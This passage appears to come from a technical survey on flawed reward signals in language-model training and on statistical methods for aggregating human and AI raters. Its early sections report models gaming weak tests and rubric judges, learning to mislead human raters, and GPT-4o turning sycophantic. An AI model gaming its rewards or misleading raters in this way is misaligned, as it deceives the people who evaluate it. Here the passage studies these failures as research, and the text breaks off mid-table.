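Some false acceptances are systematic but hard to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied unit tests that miss bugs. MBPP, a set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and a later extension has about 105. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, using five random seeds for each.

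After 400 steps of training, the original, weak tests had given 8.37 points more reward than the other tests. On held-out problems, the models trained with the weak tests scored 0.20 points lower than the others, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher. Both groups had improved on the starting model. The weak tests therefore inflated the reward without a measurable effect on ability.

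The policy could have learned from the mistakes, because in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all of the positive advantage went to those programs. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at about 15% throughout. It also did not grow over 800 steps in two other small models, although the test on one of them could have missed a moderate rise. When Zhang checked the 2,821 suspect programs from the Qwen runs, only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests.

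Zhang found that the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and that training did not make them more dominant. A plausible explanation is that a program with a given bug passes the tests for only one problem. A program that mishandles empty lists, for example, gets no reward on a problem whose tests include one, whereas "Certainly" works on every sum. The result comes from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find a trick that works on more problems.

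A program that grades answers can be tricked this way. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models are supposed to work out a general rule, but the grading program checks only whether they label the examples correctly. Trained models learned to list the labels one by one without finding the rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard problems. This shortcut works on any problem of this type. The reward began to diverge from true performance after about 250 training steps.

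Wrong answer keys built from a model's own mistakes are a less clear-cut case. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with smaller shares of wrong keys, as well as the full set described earlier. The model lost 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and the loss grew steadily to 9.8 points when all of them were.

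When all of these keys were wrong, the model received about two and a half times as much reward as with correct keys, because it already tended to make the mistakes they contained. Zhu and Kang describe this as the model exploiting its own flawed habits, whereas Gupta and Joshi class the errors as ones the model cannot exploit. They differ partly because they define exploitation differently. The model does receive reward for wrong answers, but each key rewards a different mistake, so it cannot learn one response that succeeds everywhere. With all keys wrong, it did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. Its best single answers were still slightly better than before training, but given several attempts it solved fewer problems than before.

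Human mistakes can do as much harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than those trained on the originals.

### When a rubric replaces the answer key

Open-ended questions give the model being trained more room to satisfy the judge without improving. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. During training, either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) decided which rubric criteria each answer met. Three leading models from different companies later checked these decisions.

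Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited a medical criterion in 10.3% of its decisions, according to a majority of the three models. To see what training added, the researchers compared the policy with its earlier version every 25 steps and looked only at criteria that had just gained credit. Under the weak judge, all three models rejected 39% of these new medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. Under the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

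Such a rise can occur even if the policy isn't making more mistakes. If genuine improvements become rarer while the judge makes as many errors as before, the errors will form a larger share of the new credits. But other evidence shows that training had started to harm the policy. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Each setting had only one training run, although the rise in wrong credits also appeared with two larger policies.

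The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In the first case, for example, it might credit "tells the patient to stop the drug and call a doctor" when the answer mentioned only calling a doctor. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

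Using a stronger judge in training does not fix a flawed rubric. The three leading models compared answers to medical prompts from the policy trained with the stronger judge and from the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content.

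The AI judges' preferences might explain part of this reversal, since Lukassen and colleagues found that recent models mark down padded answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found that after rubric training in medicine, answers covered more criteria than the untrained model's but were less appropriate, as measured by separate criteria from physicians. One answer took more than 2,000 characters to reach the advice to call 911. The paper suggests that length is not the main problem, because shortening the answers recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness. Giving credit only when a whole group of related criteria was met recovered a third of it, with the wording of the criteria unchanged.

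Nobody had fully identified the judges' biases in these studies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases instead. They gave answers a bonus for particular words, a set format, blessing phrases or self-praise, and tested each bias on two datasets. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally started sooner when answers with the rewarded feature were also more likely to be good, which fits the role of conditional advantage in the arithmetic task.

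Biases that the policy took longer to find were not safer. On the instruction-following dataset, self-praise was the last bias the policy exploited and the least associated with good answers, yet it left the model with a score of 23.7, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted bias and 31.7 before training. In the arithmetic task, unhelpful triggers of moderate rarity had faded away. The difference in how rewards were calculated can explain this. A correct arithmetic answer earned 1 with or without the trigger, so a policy that was usually right had little to gain from the trigger. Wang and colleagues added the bonus to whatever the answer had earned, so self-praise increased the reward of even an excellent answer. A reward model that adds a little for every extra word creates the same permanent incentive.

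People can also deliberately write text that makes AI judges approve bad answers, and Gupta and Joshi cite cases in which policies came across such text during training.

### When people become easier to convince

Human raters can become less accurate for the same reason. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. People approved more answers from the trained models than from the same models before training, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

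The models learned to mislead raters without being told to, because answers earned reward for looking right, and on these tasks looking right was easier to learn than being right. The time limit probably made the raters easier to convince, and the models were much weaker than current ones. But the basic problem applies more widely, because a false-positive rate measured on the original model's answers can be far lower than the rate on the trained model's answers.

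Mistakes can become harder to spot even without training against the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, in which an AI judge without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Stronger judges do not necessarily solve the problem. They also cite *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, in which models trained with judges that reason before deciding learned to write answers that also fooled the trusted judge used to evaluate them.

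On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

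Before release, standard evaluations were positive, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. The user trial could not have settled whether the model was sycophantic, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separated their effects, so it is unknown how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

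## Combining raters who err independently

If several raters judge the same pair of answers, a developer can combine their verdicts before training starts, and mistakes that differ from rater to rater partly cancel out. Most methods assume that raters err independently, meaning that among items with the same correct verdict, one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. Raters who share blind spots break this assumption, so combining their verdicts requires different methods.

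The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote. By Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority in a large enough group of independent voters is almost certain to be right if each voter is right more than half the time, and almost certain to be wrong if each is right less than half the time.

In a small group, one inverted rater can make the majority vote less accurate than a single good rater. Suppose three raters have accuracies of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The two good raters are both right 49% of the time, and the majority is then right whatever the third rater does. They disagree 42% of the time, and the third rater then decides the vote, correctly in a fifth of cases. That adds 8.4 percentage points, so the majority is right 57.4% of the time, compared with 70% for either good rater alone. Removing the third rater and settling ties with a coin toss brings accuracy back to 70%. Reversing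 the third rater's votes instead raises that rater's accuracy to 0.8 and the majority's to 82.6%.

### How much each vote should count

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better answer before anyone votes. A rater with accuracy *p* votes for A with probability *p* if A is better and 1 − *p* if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. When raters err independently, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

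$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ better} \mid \text{votes})}{P(B \text{ better} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here v_i is +1 if rater *i* votes for A and −1 if they vote for B. Choosing A whenever the sum is positive gives the highest possible accuracy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) includes a proof.

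The table adds the information that one vote carries about which answer is better, in bits. A perfect rater would provide one bit.

| Accuracy | Weight | Information per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0.53 |

A rater with an accuracy of 0.5 is equally likely to vote for A whether A or B is better, so the vote carries no information. An accuracy of 0.2 is further from 0.5 than an accuracy of 0.7, and the vote of a rater at 0.2 carries more than twice as much information once someone knows to reverse it. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the same point about voters with negative weights.

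With these weights, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a split one. If all three raters in the example vote for A, the weights add up to 0.31, which means a 58% chance that A is better. If the inverted rater votes for B instead, the sum rises to 3.08 and the chance to 96%.

Many weighting schemes don't use this information. The standard weighted majority vote in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, a survey by Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), allows only weights of zero or more. Such a scheme can give the inverted rater zero weight but cannot reverse that rater's votes, so its accuracy in the example cannot exceed 70%.

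Developers have good reason for caution because they have to estimate accuracies, and errors near 0, 0.5 or 1 have large effects. A rater who answers all 20 test questions correctly has an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight, which would override everyone else. A rater whose true accuracy is 0.55 has a 25% chance of getting fewer than half of 20 questions right, and the formula would then reverse the judgements of a slightly useful rater. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* warns that the optimal weights can cause problems in practice, though it concludes that weights with random errors can rescue almost any group of incompetent voters.

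### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates and the correct verdicts together, using only the ratings. They had medical records in mind, where several people write down a patient's answers and nobody knows which version is right.

Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each possible verdict for each possible truth. For a rater who accepts or rejects answers, the matrix contains the true-positive and false-positive rates and their complements. An acceptance adds ln(TPR/FPR) to the log-odds that an answer is good, and a rejection adds ln((1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR)). For the earlier judge who accepts 60% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, these weights are 0.69 and −0.56. Swapping the two rates changes the sign of both weights. A simpler version, the one-coin model, gives each rater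 a single accuracy for all items.

The method for fitting the model, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between estimating the raters and estimating the verdicts:

1. Start with a guess at the correct verdicts, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as true and work out how often each rater matches it (the maximisation step).
3. Use these accuracies to calculate a new probability for each verdict, with the weights above (the expectation step).
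4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle. From the second round on, each possible verdict counts in proportion to its probability.

With unlimited data from the three raters in the example, the one-coin version gives these estimates:

| Round | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Final | 0.70 | 0.20 |

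The third rater, whose judgements are inverted, looks fairly accurate at first because the majority includes that rater's own vote. But the first two raters agree on 58% of comparisons, and the third usually contradicts them when they do. As the algorithm gives more weight to the first two, its estimate of the third rater's accuracy falls below 0.5 and that rater's weight becomes negative.

EM's result depends on the starting guess. If EM starts with every majority verdict reversed, it settles on accuracies of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, which fit the votes equally well. It can also stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) address this by splitting the raters into three groups and estimating a starting point from patterns in the groups' average votes. They prove that EM then recovers every correct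 label with high probability, given enough raters and items. The proof allows individual raters to be inverted, but it requires the average rater in each group to favour the correct label over any particular wrong one.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A spectral method can estimate the same accuracies directly from how often raters agree. Record each vote as +1 for A or −1 for B and multiply two raters' votes on the same comparison. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. Let *r* = 2*p* − 1 be a rater's reliability, which is the earlier index 1 − 2*e* applied to one person. When two raters err independently, the average of their products is

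$$m_{ij} = r_i r_j$$

This works because each vote is the correct verdict multiplied by +1 if the rater is right and −1 if the rater is wrong. The correct verdict appears in both votes, so multiplying them together cancels it out.

The three raters have reliabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6. An analyst who sees only their votes would find an average product of 0.16 for the two good raters and −0.24 for each of them with the third. Three products are enough to find the size of each reliability:

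$$|r_1| = \sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times (-0.24)}{-0.24}} = 0.4$$

The same calculation gives 0.4 for the second rater and √(0.24 × 0.24/0.16) = 0.6 for the third. The signs of the products show that the first two raters are on the same side and the third opposes them. With more raters, the products form a large table, and its eigenvectors (directions that summarise the main pattern in the numbers) give all the reliabilities at once. The name "spectral" comes from this step.

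Agreement alone cannot show which side is right. Reliabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6 produce the same products as −0.4, −0.4 and 0.6, so the analyst has to add an assumption. In their version for one-coin raters, Zhang and colleagues assume that the average accuracy is above chance and reverse every estimate if it comes out below. Others assume that most raters are better than chance, or that one particular rater is. These assumptions can lead to different answers:

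| True accuracies | Average is above chance | Most raters are above chance | Rater 1 is above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.2 | right side | right side | right side |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | wrong side | right side | right side |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 | right side | wrong side | right side |
| 0.8, 0.3, 0.3 | wrong side | wrong side | right side |

When the method treats inverted raters as reliable and reverses the good raters' votes, its estimates fit the votes as well as the correct estimates would.

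Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated tasks with 100 raters, each of whom labelled about a fifth of the tasks. They drew each rater's accuracy on each of the two classes at random between 0.3 and 0.9, so about two in nine raters had a negative J. Majority voting got 18.9% of the tasks wrong, while Dawid-Skene got 7.6% wrong whether EM started from the majority vote or the spectral estimates.

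They also compared methods on five sets of human labels. The table gives the percentage of items that each method labelled wrongly.

| Task | Majority vote | EM from majority vote | EM from spectral estimates | An earlier spectral method alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 24.1 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 27.8 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 10.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 49.1 |
| Quality of documents | 34.9 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 43.0 |
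| Dog breeds | 19.6 | 16.7 | 16.9 | – |
| Relevance of web pages | 26.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 | – |

Estimating each rater's errors clearly helped on all five tasks. The more elaborate starting point made little difference, and on the bird task almost the whole gap comes from one image. The older spectral method did worse than majority voting on all three tasks it could handle. Its theory requires every rater to label every item. The text and document tasks were far from meeting that requirement, but the bird raters did label every image, and the method still came last there. Zhang and colleagues suspect that real raters break the method's other assumptions. A theoretical result like the one for the three raters is therefore weak evidence that agreement will reveal inverted raters in practice.

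### Spammers, adversaries and colluders

Crowdsourcing researchers distinguish spammers, who answer without regard to the item, from adversaries, who deliberately give wrong answers. A spammer has the same chance of giving each verdict whatever the truth, so all columns of the confusion matrix are the same and J is zero. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a spammer score based on this pattern, and a modified EM algorithm uses the score to remove spammers. The optimal weights for spammers are already zero, but simple voting counts them equally, so a majority vote can be close to a guess when there are many spammers and few experts.

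Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, show that one well-trained rater can be enough to identify everyone else's confusion matrix from pairwise agreement, even if nobody knows who the expert is. They suggest distributing the work so that every pair of raters labels some of the same items, which guarantees that every rater overlaps with the expert.

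The share of inverted raters a method can tolerate depends on how accurate the honest and inverted raters are. If the method requires independent raters to be more accurate than chance on average, and honest raters are right 80% of the time and inverted raters 40%, the requirement is met until three-quarters of the group is inverted. If honest raters are right only 60% of the time and inverted raters 20%, it is met only until a quarter of the group is inverted.

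Adversaries who coordinate are harder to handle because they agree with one another, and these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) assume that most raters follow the one-coin model and allow the rest to behave in any way. The honest raters' average products still follow the formula r_i r_j, but products that involve an adversary may not. The algorithm fits reliabilities to the products and filters out extreme values as it goes.

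*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) uses full confusion matrices and looks for a group of raters whose agreement rates fit a common mathematical pattern. Its algorithm splits the raters into two groups and needs an extra assumption to decide which group is honest. If the larger group is assumed to be honest, the method tolerates adversaries up to half of the total, as do Ma and Olshevsky's method and two earlier ones. If one rater is known to be trustworthy, that rater's group counts as honest, and the method can tolerate many more adversaries. In principle, the number of honest raters then only has to exceed the square of the number of possible verdicts, so with 60 raters and three verdicts, ten honest raters would be enough.

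The algorithm then combines the suspected adversaries' votes into one vote and adds it to the honest group as one more rater. This removes the adversaries' advantage in numbers but keeps any information in their votes. If the adversaries are reliably wrong, Dawid-Skene can give their combined vote a negative weight.

Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 raters and 5,000 items. In one test, the adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on half the items and the correct answer on the rest. As the number of adversaries grew, the accuracy of ordinary Dawid-Skene quickly fell to about 50%, the same as the adversaries' own accuracy. It did worse than a majority vote until half the raters were adversaries, presumably because it estimated that raters who agreed perfectly were highly accurate. When most raters were honest, the new method was the most accurate of those tested. The version with one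 trusted rater also remained accurate when adversaries were well over half of the raters.

A second kind of adversary colluded on some items but otherwise made independent mistakes, as an honest rater would. The new method detected these adversaries when they were numerous or corrupted many items. When they corrupted only a few items, the method put all the raters in one group and found no adversaries.

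### Raters who are wrong only on some items

Honest raters with a local inversion resemble this second kind of adversary, since they are also reliable on most items. Dawid-Skene gives each rater one set of error rates for all items. It would therefore give the earlier rater, who is inverted on unwelcome truths, a single weight of 1.95, when the right weights are 2.94 on ordinary comparisons and −1.39 on the others. Giving this rater extra influence because of a good average makes the combined verdict worse on unwelcome truths.

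One remedy is to let a rater's confusion matrix depend on the item. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that this is fundamentally difficult without correct labels, because a change in the votes on some class of items could come from a change in the correct labels or in how the raters judge. COINNet, one of the methods they review, assumes that each rater's confusion matrix is constant except on occasional items, which it treats as outliers. On ImageNet-15N, a set of images with human labels, it reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 81.1% for the next best method. Its lead on the other two datasets was 2.0 and 0.4 points. This is promising for rare exceptions, but a rater who is inverted on a tenth of the data may not fit the assumption.

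If a developer suspects that raters misjudge a class of items, a few trusted labels can replace the assumption. The survey describes a method that uses items with known answers to estimate a separate confusion matrix for items about each of two social groups. It then chooses raters to maximise accuracy while meeting fairness conditions, such as equal false-positive rates for both groups. The same approach would work for unwelcome truths if someone had labelled them as a separate class.

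### Applying these methods to preference data

A comparison is a vote with two options, so all of these methods can apply to preference data. If the order of the answers is random, A and B are equally likely to be better, as the weights above assume. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each rater has a personal accuracy. Let *a* be the probability that a rater reports a preference as it should be. Then

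$$P(\text{rater chooses } A) = a\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-a)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

where r_A and r_B are now the scores of the two answers. Training estimates the scores and every rater's *a* together. The corrected DPO loss described earlier assumes one flip rate for all labels, whereas this model can discover that most raters flip 10% of their labels and one flips 80%. It then learns from that rater's labels in reverse.

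Agreement-based methods need several raters to judge the same items, but that is expensive, and preference datasets often have only one label per comparison. The model can also work without this overlap, because a reward model predicts scores from text and so can connect raters who judged different answers. A rater whose choices contradict the scores learned from everyone else will get a low *a*.

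But it has the same ambiguity as before, because reversing every score and replacing every *a* with 1 − *a* leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. If training settles on the wrong version, all of the reward model's scores will be reversed, so the developer again needs either an assumption about the average rater or a rater known to be good.

Evidence from language models is still limited. The survey cites two studies that combined several people's preferences by weighted majority voting before RLHF, and reports promising improvements. It lists how to model errors in preference data and how to design efficient algorithms as open problems.

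### When disagreement reflects different values

All these methods assume that each comparison has one correct verdict. When raters want different things, that assumption fails, and a method that gives a rater negative weight can treat their preference as a vote for the option they rejected.

Suppose ten people compare brief replies with detailed ones. Seven prefer brief replies and three prefer detailed ones, and each votes for their preference 90% of the time. Starting from the majority vote, Dawid-Skene labels the brief reply correct and estimates that the seven are 90% accurate and the three are 10% accurate. It gives each of the seven a weight of 2.20 and each of the three a weight of −2.20, so a vote for detail from any of the three counts as evidence for brevity.

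Suppose one detailed reply is so useful that four of the seven vote for it, along with all three of the others. Seven of the ten people prefer it, but the method counts the three others' votes against it. The weighted sum is 2.20 × (4 − 3 − 3), or −4.4, so the method chooses the brief reply and calculates a 99% chance that this is correct. A simple majority vote would have chosen the detailed reply, because it counts every vote for an answer in that answer's favor.

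Much of the disagreement in preference data is legitimate. If a developer pooled the joke-loving Reddit users and the more serious annotators from the study by Movva and colleagues, and estimated a single accuracy for each person, the smaller group's judgements could look inverted on any comparison that depended on humour.

Whether a negative weight is legitimate depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters play. Reversing a rater who is consistently wrong makes sense if raters are extending the designers' judgement or providing evidence about facts. But if they have authority over what the system should do, a negative weight counts some of their votes in favour of the option they rejected. A developer cannot tell from the votes which situation applies, because three people with opposite tastes and three people who misread the instructions can produce the same pattern.

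Questions with known answers can help to distinguish a rater who has the scale backwards from one who merely likes detail. The first will get factual comparisons wrong too, while the second should get them right. Another safeguard is to set negative weights to zero. In the example of the useful detailed reply, this would leave a 4–3 vote in its favour, though it would still ignore the three people who like detail. For the original three raters, one of whom really is inverted, it would reduce accuracy from 82.6% to 70%.

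A better option may be to keep groups of raters apart. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a method for raters whose errors are related, perhaps because they had the same training. It groups raters by how their votes correlate, estimates a verdict for each group, and then combines those verdicts into one. In a simulation with 80 raters in four groups, both majority voting and Dawid-Skene were more accurate when they took the groups into account. If the groups differ in their values, a developer can skip the last step and train a separate reward model on each group's verdicts. Raters who like detail would then get a reward model that favours detail, which could serve users who share their taste.

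Training a separate reward model for each group of raters requires more data, since each model learns from only part of the ratings, and some raters in a group may still disagree with the rest. Grouping raters by agreement also cannot show why the groups differ. The developer might train a reward model on people who misread the instructions. Finding this out would require factual comparisons or the raters' explanations.

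## Combining raters who share the same errors

If raters tend to be wrong about the same items, adding more of them helps less than the theory of independent voters predicts. Survey statisticians have a standard way to measure the loss. For n raters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Each rater's record for an item is 1 if the rater is wrong and 0 if the rater is right, and these records have variance v. The average of n raters' records has variance v/n if their errors are independent, and v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n if each pair of raters' errors has correlation r. The effective number of votes is the number of independent raters whose average has the same variance. Nine raters with a correlation of 0.44 count as 9/4.52, or about two. More raters of the same kind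 would barely help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2.3 here.

The formula depends on the correlation between raters' errors, not between their verdicts. Two excellent judges agree on almost everything because both are right, and the formula does not penalise that agreement.

A low effective number shows that raters' errors coincide, but not why they do. Two panels of nine raters illustrate this, with every rater in both panels right 87.5% of the time. In the first panel, the raters resemble the earlier rater who is inverted on unwelcome truths. Each is right on 95% of ordinary comparisons and on 20% of the tenth where the truth is unwelcome, and their errors are independent within each class. In the second panel, the raters are always right on three-quarters of the items and guess on the rest.

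| | Shared blind spot | Shared guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Effective number of votes | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Majority accuracy, easier items | almost 100% | 100% |
| Majority accuracy, harder items | 2% | 50% |
| Majority accuracy, all items | 90.2% | 87.5% |

Nine independent raters with the same individual accuracy would reach 99.8%. Both panels fall well short of that and have almost the same effective number of votes, but only the panel with the blind spot gives a reversed signal on part of the data, even though its overall accuracy is higher. Voting makes the reversal worse, lowering accuracy on unwelcome truths from 20% for one rater to 2% for the panel.

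### Nine AI judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The models also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is known.

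Kohli computed the correlation between errors for each of the 36 pairs of judges and used the average as r. The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated, so Kohli also tried a measure without that assumption, the number of judges divided by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. On MNLI, the two methods gave 2.18 and 2.16 effective votes.

To predict how a panel of independent judges would perform, Kohli sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Kohli then measured how often each judge gave each label at each level, and simulated judges voting independently with the same error rates.

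| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction on the language-inference datasets. The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it elsewhere. However, a developer needs trusted labels to know which judge is best.

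Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The shared errors leaned toward "contradiction". About half of the 51 questions that every judge got wrong involved mistakenly choosing that label, although it was correct for only 16.5% of all questions.

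Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.05 higher than pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the judges' output made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

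Some of these shared errors may be legitimate disagreement with the human majority. On 22 of the 51 questions that all the judges got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators chose the "correct" label. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the result. The judges still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and the correlation was highest on RewardBench, whose answers do not depend on an annotator vote.

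Kohli also tested whether other ways of combining votes would help. Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers changed little. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting on any dataset. A third method weighted votes to offset correlated errors. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

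Kohli concludes that the limit comes from the judges, not the algorithm, and that no weighting can extract a third independent perspective from about two effective votes. The formula doesn't support a claim this strong, because the effective number of votes describes a simple average, and other combinations can do better. Suppose one judge scores quality plus length and another scores only length. Subtracting the second score from the first recovers quality exactly, even though the second judge is useless alone and shares the first one's bias.

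### When the pattern of agreement carries information

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, model the dependence between judges directly. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes neighbouring magnets that tend to align. Let J_j be 1 if judge j accepts an answer and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one. The probability of a set of votes is

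$$P(J \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z_y}\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

The number h_j describes judge j's own tendency to accept. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to accept together and negative if they tend not to. Z_y makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the probability for good answers by the probability for bad ones and taking logarithms gives the evidence in the votes:

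$$\text{constant} + \sum_j \big(h_j^{(1)}-h_j^{(0)}\big)J_j + \sum_{j<k}\big(W_{jk}^{(1)}-W_{jk}^{(0)}\big)J_jJ_k$$

If the couplings are the same for good and bad answers, the last sum disappears and the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with weights that account for the correlation. If the couplings differ, the best rule also depends on which judges accepted together, because their agreement is itself evidence about the answer.

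In one example, two of three judges accept an answer and the third rejects it, although the two who accept it almost never accept the same answer. Even with each judge's exact acceptance rates, a rule that assumes independence calculates a 97% chance that the answer is good, when the true chance is 4%. Ignoring dependence can therefore reverse a verdict, but this pattern of votes would occur on only about one item in 400.

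The main theoretical result is that the damage can persist with any number of judges. It concerns judges who vote almost independently on bad answers but largely together on good ones. Suppose each judge accepts 40% of bad answers. On 80% of good answers, about 90% of the judges accept, and on the other 20%, only about 10% do. Each judge then accepts 74% of good answers (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%), well above the 40% for bad ones.

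With a large panel, a rule that assumes judges err independently accepts an answer if more than about 58% of them accept it. It therefore rejects the 20% of good answers that the block rejects, and adding judges only increases the confidence it assigns to those rejections. Bad answers always get about 40% acceptance, while good ones get about 90% or 10%, so a rule that accounted for this pattern would treat near-unanimous rejection as a sign that an answer is good, and would make almost no mistakes.

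This works only because raters never reject a bad answer almost unanimously. If they sometimes did, the votes alone could not distinguish those answers from the good ones that the block rejects. The theorem also assumes that the rule uses the true probabilities. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a rule estimated from unlabelled votes would have the same advantage.

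Their rules, which they estimated from judges' votes without correct labels, did well in practice. The ten judges included three Claude 4.5 models, several Llama models and two versions of DeepSeek. They decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is factually correct.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
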